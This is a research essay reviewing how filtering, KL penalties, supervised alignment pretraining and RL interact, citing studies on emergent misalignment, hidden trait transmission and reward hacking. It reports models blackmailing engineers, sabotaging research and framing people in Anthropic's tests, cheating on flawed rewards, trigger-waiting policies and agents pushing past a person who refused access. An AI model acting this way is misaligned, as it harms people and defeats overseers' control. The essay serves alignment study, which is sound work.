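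Developers can also leave the model unchanged and apply the pass mark when it is used, by drawing answers until one passes. This gives the exact filtered distribution, which training only approximates. It takes 1/*Z* draws on average, so ten for an acceptance rate of 10 percent and about 100,000 for the business plan. Needing so many draws at least makes extreme filtering hard to do by accident. In 2025, Mohamad Chehade and colleagues proposed a mixed approach that maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. The thresholds limit how far the model can sacrifice harmlessness, but the helpfulness reward can still be over-optimised.

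### When the reference model is only an imitation

All these limits compare the trained model with its reference model. For language models, the reference is a system that learned to predict what people write, which is not the same as the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this difference matters most in new situations.

In a situation unlike anything in its data, a good predictor should give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of one in a thousand. A filter that accepts one answer in a thousand could then produce this action every time. The policy would respect the 1/*Z* limit, but it would take the action more often than any multiple of the human rate, which is zero. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues show that the trained policy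 and the trusted people can both be close to the imitator in KL divergence while the policy is infinitely far from the people.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. One explanation of human behaviour is that people act normally, and another is that they act normally until some specific event that has never happened, then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the second explanation's program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An RL policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator over its entire lifetime.

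More data barely helps, because any dataset will still lack some event that could serve as a trigger. Adding data rules out only the simplest of these events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Suppose Δ is 100 bits, which is 69 in the units used for KL divergence so far. A single filter that accepts 10 percent of answers multiplies probabilities by at most ten, so it could not make such an unlikely explanation matter. But an agent that picks from the top 10 percent at every step can add as much as 2.3 to its divergence each time, so it can reach 69 after thirty steps. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for long-running agents than for a model that answers one question.

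Real language models are not ideal imitators, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They nevertheless finetuned a language model by RL, using the open model Mixtral as the reference. Mixtral tended to leave some probability on simple behaviours, and the RL policy exploited this. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim that RL can amplify an imitator's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the policies with the highest rewards are simple, which the full argument also needs.

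Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, and found it much worse than KL divergence. A policy allowed to move 1 percent of its probability can do anything 1 percent of the time, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

They propose a different kind of imitator, which asks a person for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. In theory, this prevents RL from exploiting the uncertainty. But the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test. Such an imitator might also ask for help most often on new and difficult tasks, where a smarter model would be most useful and people would be least able to advise it. Without such an imitator, a pass mark is only as safe as the reference model's behaviour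 in situations its training data didn't cover.

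## How well does supervised alignment training work?

A pass mark or a KL penalty keeps a model near the behaviour it starts with, so the result depends heavily on how good that behaviour is. Researchers have tried to improve this starting behaviour through supervised training, in models ranging from one with 124 million parameters to Anthropic's Claude. The training usually improves the behaviour it targets, but models also learn unintended things from the examples.

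### Labelling text during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), two years before Dearnaley's post. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for three separate aims: avoiding toxic language, not revealing personal information, and following Python's official style guide. An automatic rater scored each sentence or line of the training text. The researchers put a "good" marker before segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.

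The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training hardly reduced the models' general language abilities, but it did reduce their coding ability. Removing the worst-scoring text from the training data also improved behaviour, but for two of the three aims it reduced the models' abilities more than any other method.

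Korbak and colleagues also compared conditional training with two offline RL methods. One, reward-weighted regression, multiplies the loss on each segment by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the segment's score. In theory this gives the exact solution of the RL objective, with the training text in place of the reference model. In practice both methods improved behaviour only slightly and made the models considerably less capable. This supports Dearnaley's preference for labels over scores, though only for two algorithms and very small models. Korbak and colleagues also tried finetuning by RL with a KL penalty, but left out the results because supervised finetuning worked better.

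Labelling the text from the start of training worked better than labelling it only in the second half, with a misbehaviour score for personal information of 0.0013 compared with 0.0018. The difference was larger when another language model wrote prompts to provoke bad behaviour, basing each new round on the prompts that had worked best. This attacker needed ten rounds to make the model trained with labels throughout leak as much personal information as a finetuned model did after one. But the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds, so the attacker had not yet found all the model's weaknesses.

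The main problem with the experiment is that the same automatic raters labelled the training text and scored the results. If the toxicity rater misses polite insults, a model can learn to write them and still get an excellent score.

### Refusing harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used larger models (1.7 billion parameters) and a more elaborate method. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote the moderately harmful text to explain the dangers. It turned the worst text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

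The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text. When the model generated text, a search program looked one token ahead and discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the warning tag.

The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. The last row covers models that were finetuned for safety and then on harmless school mathematics problems.

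| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety finetuning | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety finetuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics finetuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

A commenter who discussed these results with Dearnaley pointed out that ordinary safety finetuning accounted for most of the reduction. It cut the standard model's rate by a factor of 28, whereas safety pretraining cut it by a factor of 1.5, or 3.8 with the search. The commenter also thought it misleading to call the later increase marginal, because mathematics finetuning brought the rate back to 88 percent of its original level for the standard model and 72 percent for the full method. Dearnaley agreed that the wording was debatable but noted that the full method had the lowest rate at every stage.

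Safety finetuning was more effective, but training on mathematics problems then undid most of its effect in all three models. Good pretraining is therefore useful when a developer expects further training to weaken the safety finetuning. But about half of the difference between 44.1 and 11.6 percent comes from the search, which filters the output as the model writes it. It's also unclear whether a larger model would lose its safety finetuning so easily.

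Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time and measured the rate after mathematics finetuning. Training only on the safest text raised it from 38.8 to 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten text lowered it to 33.6 percent, then the refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent and the moral explanations to 20.0 percent. This supports Dearnaley's view that a model should learn what bad behaviour is, instead of never encountering it. Timing also mattered, since the rate was about 8 percent with warning tags in pretraining but about 30 percent when the tags appeared only in finetuning.

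These tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests. A model could refuse every one and still deceive its users or resist being shut down.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested that second kind of behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only what the training data contained about AI. Their 4,174 test questions each describe a situation and offer an AI assistant two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

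The researchers had language models write documents, including news articles, research papers and plot summaries, in which an AI faces a similar choice. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated about 2,800 documents in which the AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. Depending on the model, the good or the bad documents made up about 1 percent of the training data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

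| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 percent is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining makes a model inclined to misbehave. The model may just have no consistent view of what an AI assistant would do. The fall to 9 percent shows that the documents gave it a consistent view, and the fall on the other questions shows that it learned more than a list of answers. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, so the two sets are probably quite similar. Choosing the right action from two options is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long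 task, and these models were too weak for long tasks.

The researchers then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. When a system prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the standard model chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of cases, and the one trained on documents about aligned AIs did so in 9 percent. The comparison is tilted in favour of pretraining, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users misusing the model, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. The researchers did not test whether the difference would last through online RL.

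Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on the documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the standard model. This may be because developers can more easily train away bad behaviour that a model already represents clearly. That would fit what happened when Maini and colleagues removed all the harmful text.

Adding the documents late worked almost as well as adding them from the start. After post-training, a model that saw them only in a final billion tokens of training did about two percentage points worse than one that had seen them throughout. Korbak and Maini had found a much larger advantage to starting early. If the new result holds for larger models, developers can add alignment documents to a model they already have. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. The researchers trained each version only once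 because pretraining is so expensive, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The benefits may also be fairly narrow. The documents barely changed the models' scores on a test of broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Models trained on fictional stories about kind and loyal AIs did much worse on the questions than models trained on documents about the sort of dilemma the questions posed.

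### Copying good behaviour and learning the reasons

Anthropic looked more closely at what makes training carry over to new situations. Its researchers used tests in which a model has a goal at a fictional company and can pursue it by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 percent of the time on average. They then finetuned it on different sets of examples, all written by Claude:

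| Examples used for finetuning | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers got the examples in the third row by telling Claude to be open about its values and uncertainties while it wrote, then removing this instruction before training. The AI in the second row behaves just as well, but tends to do its job without discussing why sabotage would be wrong.

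An AI that ignores a chance to sabotage a rival may care about honesty, or it may just do whatever task comes first, and ten thousand such examples do little to show which. An AI that explains why sabotage would be dishonest is much more likely to care about honesty. In the advice examples, a person faces the temptation and the AI only gives advice, so a model can't do well on the tests just by copying them. It has to apply the same principles when it is the one acting.

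Training on near-copies of a test can also make the test useless. Anthropic found that this training reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training examples. This is an example of Goodhart's law without RL, since the developers had chosen the training data to improve the test result.

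Most of the advice data's benefit came from having Claude reread each conversation next to the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Supervised training therefore still needs a judge that can tell an excellent answer from an acceptable one. Here, Sonnet 4 could do this for its own training data, using a written standard.

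These results might instead mean that the model learned which moral explanations its developers like to see, much as Herd fears that a model could learn flattery from examples. The model's actions also changed in a setting quite different from giving advice, which is evidence against this. But after training on documents about the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap remained even in Opus 4.5, so a model can know how a character thinks without fully taking on that character's beliefs.

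In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This seems to conflict with the poor results for stories in *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic's models were probably better at drawing general lessons from fiction, and its stories included the characters' reasons as well as their actions. Anthropic doesn't know which features of the stories mattered, and it tested only its own models.

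### When narrow examples teach something broad

Supervised training can spread bad behaviour in the same way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned language models on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing like this was in the training examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

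Finetuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) finetuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice and with recommendations for extreme sports.

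The purpose an example suggests seems to matter more than its literal content. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley's team did not find the effect when the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, even though the assistant still wrote it. The original examples could teach a model either to write insecure code when someone asks for Python or to be an assistant that harms its users. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues argue models learn the second, broader behavior because it is easier for the training process to find.

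However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that after narrow finetuning, some questions bring out much more misalignment than others. They could also predict how aligned a model's answer to a question would be from its internal activity on that question before the finetuning. The effect of finetuning on a few thousand examples therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned.

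Training on ethical advice may have worked so well for Anthropic for a similar reason. A model can fit the advice by becoming more conscientious in general. A small dataset can improve or worsen a model's behaviour well beyond what the examples show, so supervised training is more powerful and less predictable than Dearnaley's argument suggests.

### Bad examples in mostly good data

Dearnaley claims that 99 percent good data gives 99 percent good behaviour. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, though not designed to test this claim, show that it can be badly wrong for prompts unlike those in the training data.

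They finetuned two OpenAI models on a mix of insecure code and good answers to ordinary chat questions. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, either alone or with an instruction to answer in a template that looked like Python code.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
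| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When nine tenths of GPT-4o's finetuning data was insecure code, it gave fewer than one misaligned answer in 250 on plain questions, but about one in four with the template. The share of insecure code made surprisingly little difference. Raising it from 20 to 90 percent increased the rate of misaligned answers with the template by less than three percentage points, and on some individual questions the model behaved better with more insecure code.

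In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were harmless. When 20 percent of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user wrote that they were bored on a road trip.

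This is all consistent with Dearnaley's claim about prompts that closely resemble the training data. A model that learned the recipes perfectly would poison every fish dish and nothing else, so a fifth of its recipes would be bad, just as in the data. But the misaligned answers went beyond poisonous recipes and insecure code, and were given to questions that had no bad examples in the data. For such questions, the proportion of bad examples is a poor guide to how often bad behaviour will appear or how serious it will be.

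The experiments also didn't test the 99 percent case, in which only 1 percent of the examples are bad. Models trained on data with only 5 percent insecure code were still misaligned when a question resembled the bad examples. At 1 percent, the effect might be weaker or persist in fewer contexts. Developers of real models would find it harder to detect, because they don't know what their remaining bad examples have in common and so wouldn't know which questions to ask.

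Further training on good examples can hide the problem without solving it. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave on prompts that looked like code. This supports Dearnaley's older argument that later training can't fully remove what a model has learned, but that argument also applies to bad examples in his own training data. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that alignment pretraining did not protect against the effect either.

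Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means adding a note to the training prompts saying that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that the model doesn't take it as a sign of its general character. This removed misalignment on ordinary questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found that similar notes could then trigger the misalignment, even if their meaning was the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had written its own training answers or when those answers included its reasoning.

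### Examples that overseers cannot judge

In all these experiments, the overseers could recognise good behaviour. People can see without help that blackmail is wrong, and in *Alignment Pretraining*, some of the models that wrote the documents were far more capable than the models trained on them. The results show that supervised training can pass on a standard that its authors understand, but the experiments didn't test what happens when the model understands the examples better than its overseers do.

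*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that a model can become misaligned from data in which a reader would see nothing wrong. Researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by finetuning it on insecure code, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. The researchers had corrupted the first model deliberately, so this doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. But the same problem could affect Dearnaley's plan to have AI models write most of the training data. A labeller could check every document, find nothing wrong and still pass on the faults of the model that wrote them.

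Overseers' honest mistakes may also do more damage than he expects. *Knowingly Wrong* concludes that training a language model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned. Overseers who know less than the model will sometimes label an answer as good when the model has learned that it is false. If training against a model's beliefs has this effect in general, the model might copy such mistakes and also learn that its job is to say things it knows are untrue.

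## Can capable models do without reinforcement learning, and does earlier alignment survive it?

Developers now use a great deal of RL to make models capable. If supervised training could produce the same abilities, they could avoid RL altogether. Byrnes expects that it can't for the most capable systems. In that case, whatever alignment a model learned earlier has to survive the RL that follows.

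### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually measure what RLVR adds with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable the model is, and pass@256 gives a rough idea of what it can do at all.

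RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Its average pass@1 is 11 percent, and its average pass@256 is nearly 100 percent. After RL, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts but B in only one of 10,000. Its average pass@1 has risen to 45 percent, but its average pass@256 has fallen to 51 percent.

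Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
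| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained with RLVR solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. For 24 of these, at least one solution used sound reasoning. The researchers also found that adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

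Newer studies have found the same thing. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the base model again caught up with the GRPO-trained one, and sometimes passed it, as the number of attempts rose to 256. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RLVR changes which answers a model produces without reshaping how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. But the effect may depend on model size. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models but mostly makes sampling more efficient at 32 billion parameters.

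### When RL finds something new

The total number of problems a model can solve can fall even as some individual problems become solvable. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, mostly early on, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

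Their explanation starts with how RLVR samples, which is typically by having the model make eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is at least one in eight, which gives a pass@256 of practically 100 percent. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it narrows the ways the model answers. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so the training worked by making the sampled wrong answers less likely.

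I would not read "unsolvable" too literally here, Chen and colleagues' result notwithstanding.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time, so some of these solutions may have been rare rather than absent. With longer training, from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely rose, from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, and pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

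Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model's pretraining covered. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then ran RL on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

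On problems of the familiar lengths, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent, but only when it trained the model on problems just beyond the familiar range (11 to 14 operations), some of which the base model could still solve. RL could also carry a skill over to problems set in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, but only if simple problems from that context had made up at least about 1 percent of pretraining. It failed when they made up 0.1 percent.

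This partly reconciles the two camps, since Yue tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, also distinguishes between knowing the steps of a solution and ever producing a complete one. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately. RL then taught them to compute *f(g(x))*, which the researchers had kept out of the earlier training. But in Qu's own experiments, some small models that performed every step reliably still learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of supervised examples of the combined task was enough for RL to start working. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on separate skills often improved those skills without reliably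 improving performance on tasks that combined them.

So RL needs some initial success to build on. On long tasks, it becomes hard to distinguish a more reliable model from a newly capable one. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would finish about once in a million attempts, for a pass@256 of 0.02 percent. If RL on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model finishes 36 percent of the time. It can now regularly do a task that the base model would almost never finish, even though it has learned no new steps.

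### Learning from an RL-trained teacher

A developer can also give a model new abilities by distillation, which means finetuning it on a stronger model's transcripts. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version finetuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The distilled version did better however many attempts the models were given, even at the largest number, where RLVR had fallen behind.

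The student in this case learned by supervised training alone, but its teacher, R1, had been trained with RL. R1 is also far larger than the student, so the result doesn't show how much of the student's gain came from R1's RL and how much from R1's pretraining. To find out, researchers would have to distil one student from R1 and another from correct answers generated by the pre-RL version of R1.

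Distillation has a safety advantage because the developer can read and filter the transcripts before the student trains on them, and never has to let the student act during training. But a student can pick up its teacher's faults from data that looks harmless, as the experiment with number sequences showed. The developer of the world's most capable model also has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

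If the base model sometimes solves a problem, developers could try to do without a teacher by using rejection sampling, which means sampling many answers from the model and training it on the correct ones. With 256 attempts per problem, Yue's base model would have produced a correct answer to about two thirds of its training problems. This supports Dearnaley's claim that labelled episodes can replace RL when they already contain what RL would find. However, rejection sampling needs the same program that RL uses to judge the answers, and when repeated in short rounds it is very close to online RL.

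For problems the base model never solves, someone has to supply examples or run RL on easier problems first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two, using a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability and then RL to consolidate what the model has learned. It reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256.

Supervised training can therefore replace RL for a developer who is following another developer's lead, and perhaps for tasks that a base model can already do occasionally. These studies don't establish whether it can replace RL in building the most capable agents. Leading developers are using more RL, so its effect on a model's earlier alignment matters a great deal.

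### RL that rewards good behaviour, and RL that corrects bad reasoning

Anthropic tested this directly in the research on documents and ethical advice. Its researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

1. One had only ordinary supervised finetuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding.
2. One first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, then had the same finetuning.
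3. One trained on the documents and then on good examples of harmless behaviour.
4. One trained on the documents and then on answers to questions about its values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through RL in environments that target harmlessness. During this training, the researchers tested them for blackmail and similar conduct and for agreement with the constitution. They also used a lighter version of their automated audit to check for misbehaviour in general. The versions with better supervised training kept their advantage. Anthropic reports that the earlier training also interacted well with RL and led to a better final model.

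This is good evidence that RL doesn't simply erase the effects of earlier training. But the RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents had taught, so it put little pressure on the models to unlearn it. Anthropic doesn't expect the same protection against reward hacking. Alignment improved during RL even in the first version, which is partly why Anthropic's researchers don't think capability training was the main source of Claude 4's blackmail. That improvement is weak support for their conclusion, because harmlessness RL doesn't include capability training.

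Anthropic's released models provide some evidence from more realistic training. The company has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on its tests for blackmail and similar conduct. But Anthropic also improved its RL environments and rewards over the same period, so these models don't show how much the supervised training contributed.

Another experiment shows how thoroughly RL can override earlier supervised finetuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) finetuned a 1-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after planting errors in some or all of the solutions. They tried 361 combinations of error type, position and frequency, then ran GRPO, rewarding correct answers.

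With two attempts per problem, models finetuned on correct solutions solved 43.6 percent before RL, and those finetuned entirely on corrupted solutions solved 13.8 percent on average. After RL, both groups solved about 60 percent. A model's accuracy before RL had almost no correlation with its accuracy afterwards. One model finetuned on just eight wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3 percent after RL, compared with 35 percent without finetuning. Misra and colleagues think the examples mainly taught the model how to lay out an answer, and that RL taught it to reason.

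The study concerns a single small model's arithmetic, not its values. Still, its result is consistent with Anthropic's if the survival of earlier behaviour depends on how the reward treats it. Misra's models lost their bad arithmetic because it lowered their reward, while Anthropic's models were rewarded for harmless behaviour and kept it. Capability RL may neither reward nor penalise the earlier behaviour, or it may reward a model for cutting corners.

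The exact solution of the RL objective shows roughly how much a good start could help in that last case. Suppose one model cheats on 1 percent of tasks, a better-aligned one cheats on one in a million, and a flawed rater scores cheating one point higher than honest work. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy cheats 99.6 percent of the time if training starts from the first model and 2.2 percent if it starts from the second. With β = 0.05, it cheats more than 99 percent of the time from either start. Many RLVR runs, including Yue's main ones, leave out the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective favours the original behaviour.

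An actual run can end well short of the optimum, because RL has almost no cheating to reinforce if the model almost never cheats. Earlier alignment may protect a model mainly by keeping bad solutions out of the outputs that RL trains on. This protection would be weakest against exploits that the model can reach by small steps or doesn't recognise as cheating.

### Before capability training or after it

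Developers who align a model before capability RL can influence which solutions it tries during RL. They can also judge its behaviour more easily, because it is less capable at that stage. *MidTool* (2026) suggests that an early advantage can last. Models trained on tool use before RL stayed ahead on tests outside the training environment, even after the others had nearly caught up in training reward. However, this was an advantage in skill, and the RL reward did not favour removing it.

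Later RL could erode a model's earlier alignment while leaving the model able to talk about it. Anthropic noticed that RL improved its models' recall of facts about the constitution without improving their alignment scores on open-ended questions, and it doesn't know why. A developer who checked only whether a model could explain its principles might miss a change in how it acts.

If developers wait until after capability RL to align a model, they can see what went wrong and correct it, and no later training will undo the correction. But they then have to judge a more capable model, which Dearnaley wants to avoid. A model that has learned to satisfy a rater may treat alignment training as another rater to satisfy. Supervised training at this stage can also leave bad behaviour that appears only on unusual prompts, as Dubiński's experiments with insecure code showed, and it can weaken the abilities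 the model gained through RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that SFT typically reduced a model's general abilities, while RL from the base model affected them least.

Developers can also run SFT and RL side by side. The same study did this by starting both from the same parameters at each step and averaging the results. Among methods that used one worked example per problem, this gave a higher pass@32 on reasoning problems than direct RL, SFT or the two in sequence. Developers might use alignment examples in the same way, so that capability RL never runs for long without a correction. Anthropic already includes harmlessness environments in its RL, but warns that as developers add more kinds of capability training, they can't assume their standard alignment data will keep generalising as well as it did.

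### One set of parameters

All of this makes it hard to use RL for capability and leave values to supervised training. Both kinds of training change the same parameters. If *A* measures how aligned the model is and capability RL changes the parameters θ by a small amount Δθ, then

$$\Delta A \approx \nabla_\theta A \cdot \Delta\theta$$

Capability RL leaves alignment unchanged only if this product is zero, and nothing in the capability reward makes it zero. A small negative effect at each step can add up over thousands of steps.

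For example, a coding agent may earn more reward if it keeps looking for ways past obstacles. That persistence is useful when the obstacle is a missing file, but it becomes a problem when the obstacle is a person who has refused the agent access. Training a model to pursue goals harder could plausibly make it more likely to use blackmail in tests like Anthropic's, even if no training task involved blackmail.

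Developers could confine the capability training to added parameters, but the model would still use these together with its original parameters whenever it acted. Capability training can also be harmless to earlier alignment, or even helpful, as it was for the largest model in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments with exploitable coding tasks.

Those experiments used flawed rewards but did not compare different kinds of supervised alignment. Anthropic compared different supervised starts but used RL that rewarded harmlessness. Researchers still need to compare supervised starts under flawed rewards. They would take identical copies of a capable base model and train some on documents and reasoned examples of good conduct, and others on the same amount of neutral text. These copies would then go through long RL on agentic tasks, such as maintaining software over many hours, with rewards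 that have known flaws. A second set of copies would do the same tasks with those flaws fixed, to separate the effect of bad rewards from that of capability training itself. Further copies would get the alignment training after RL or throughout it.

The researchers would regularly test every copy in situations unlike both the alignment examples and the RL tasks, comparing copies that had become equally capable. If the aligned copies kept behaving better even as the others learned to exploit the flawed rewards, developers could rely much more on supervised alignment. If the gap shrank steadily with more RL, they would know that supervised alignment only delays misbehavior, and roughly by how much.
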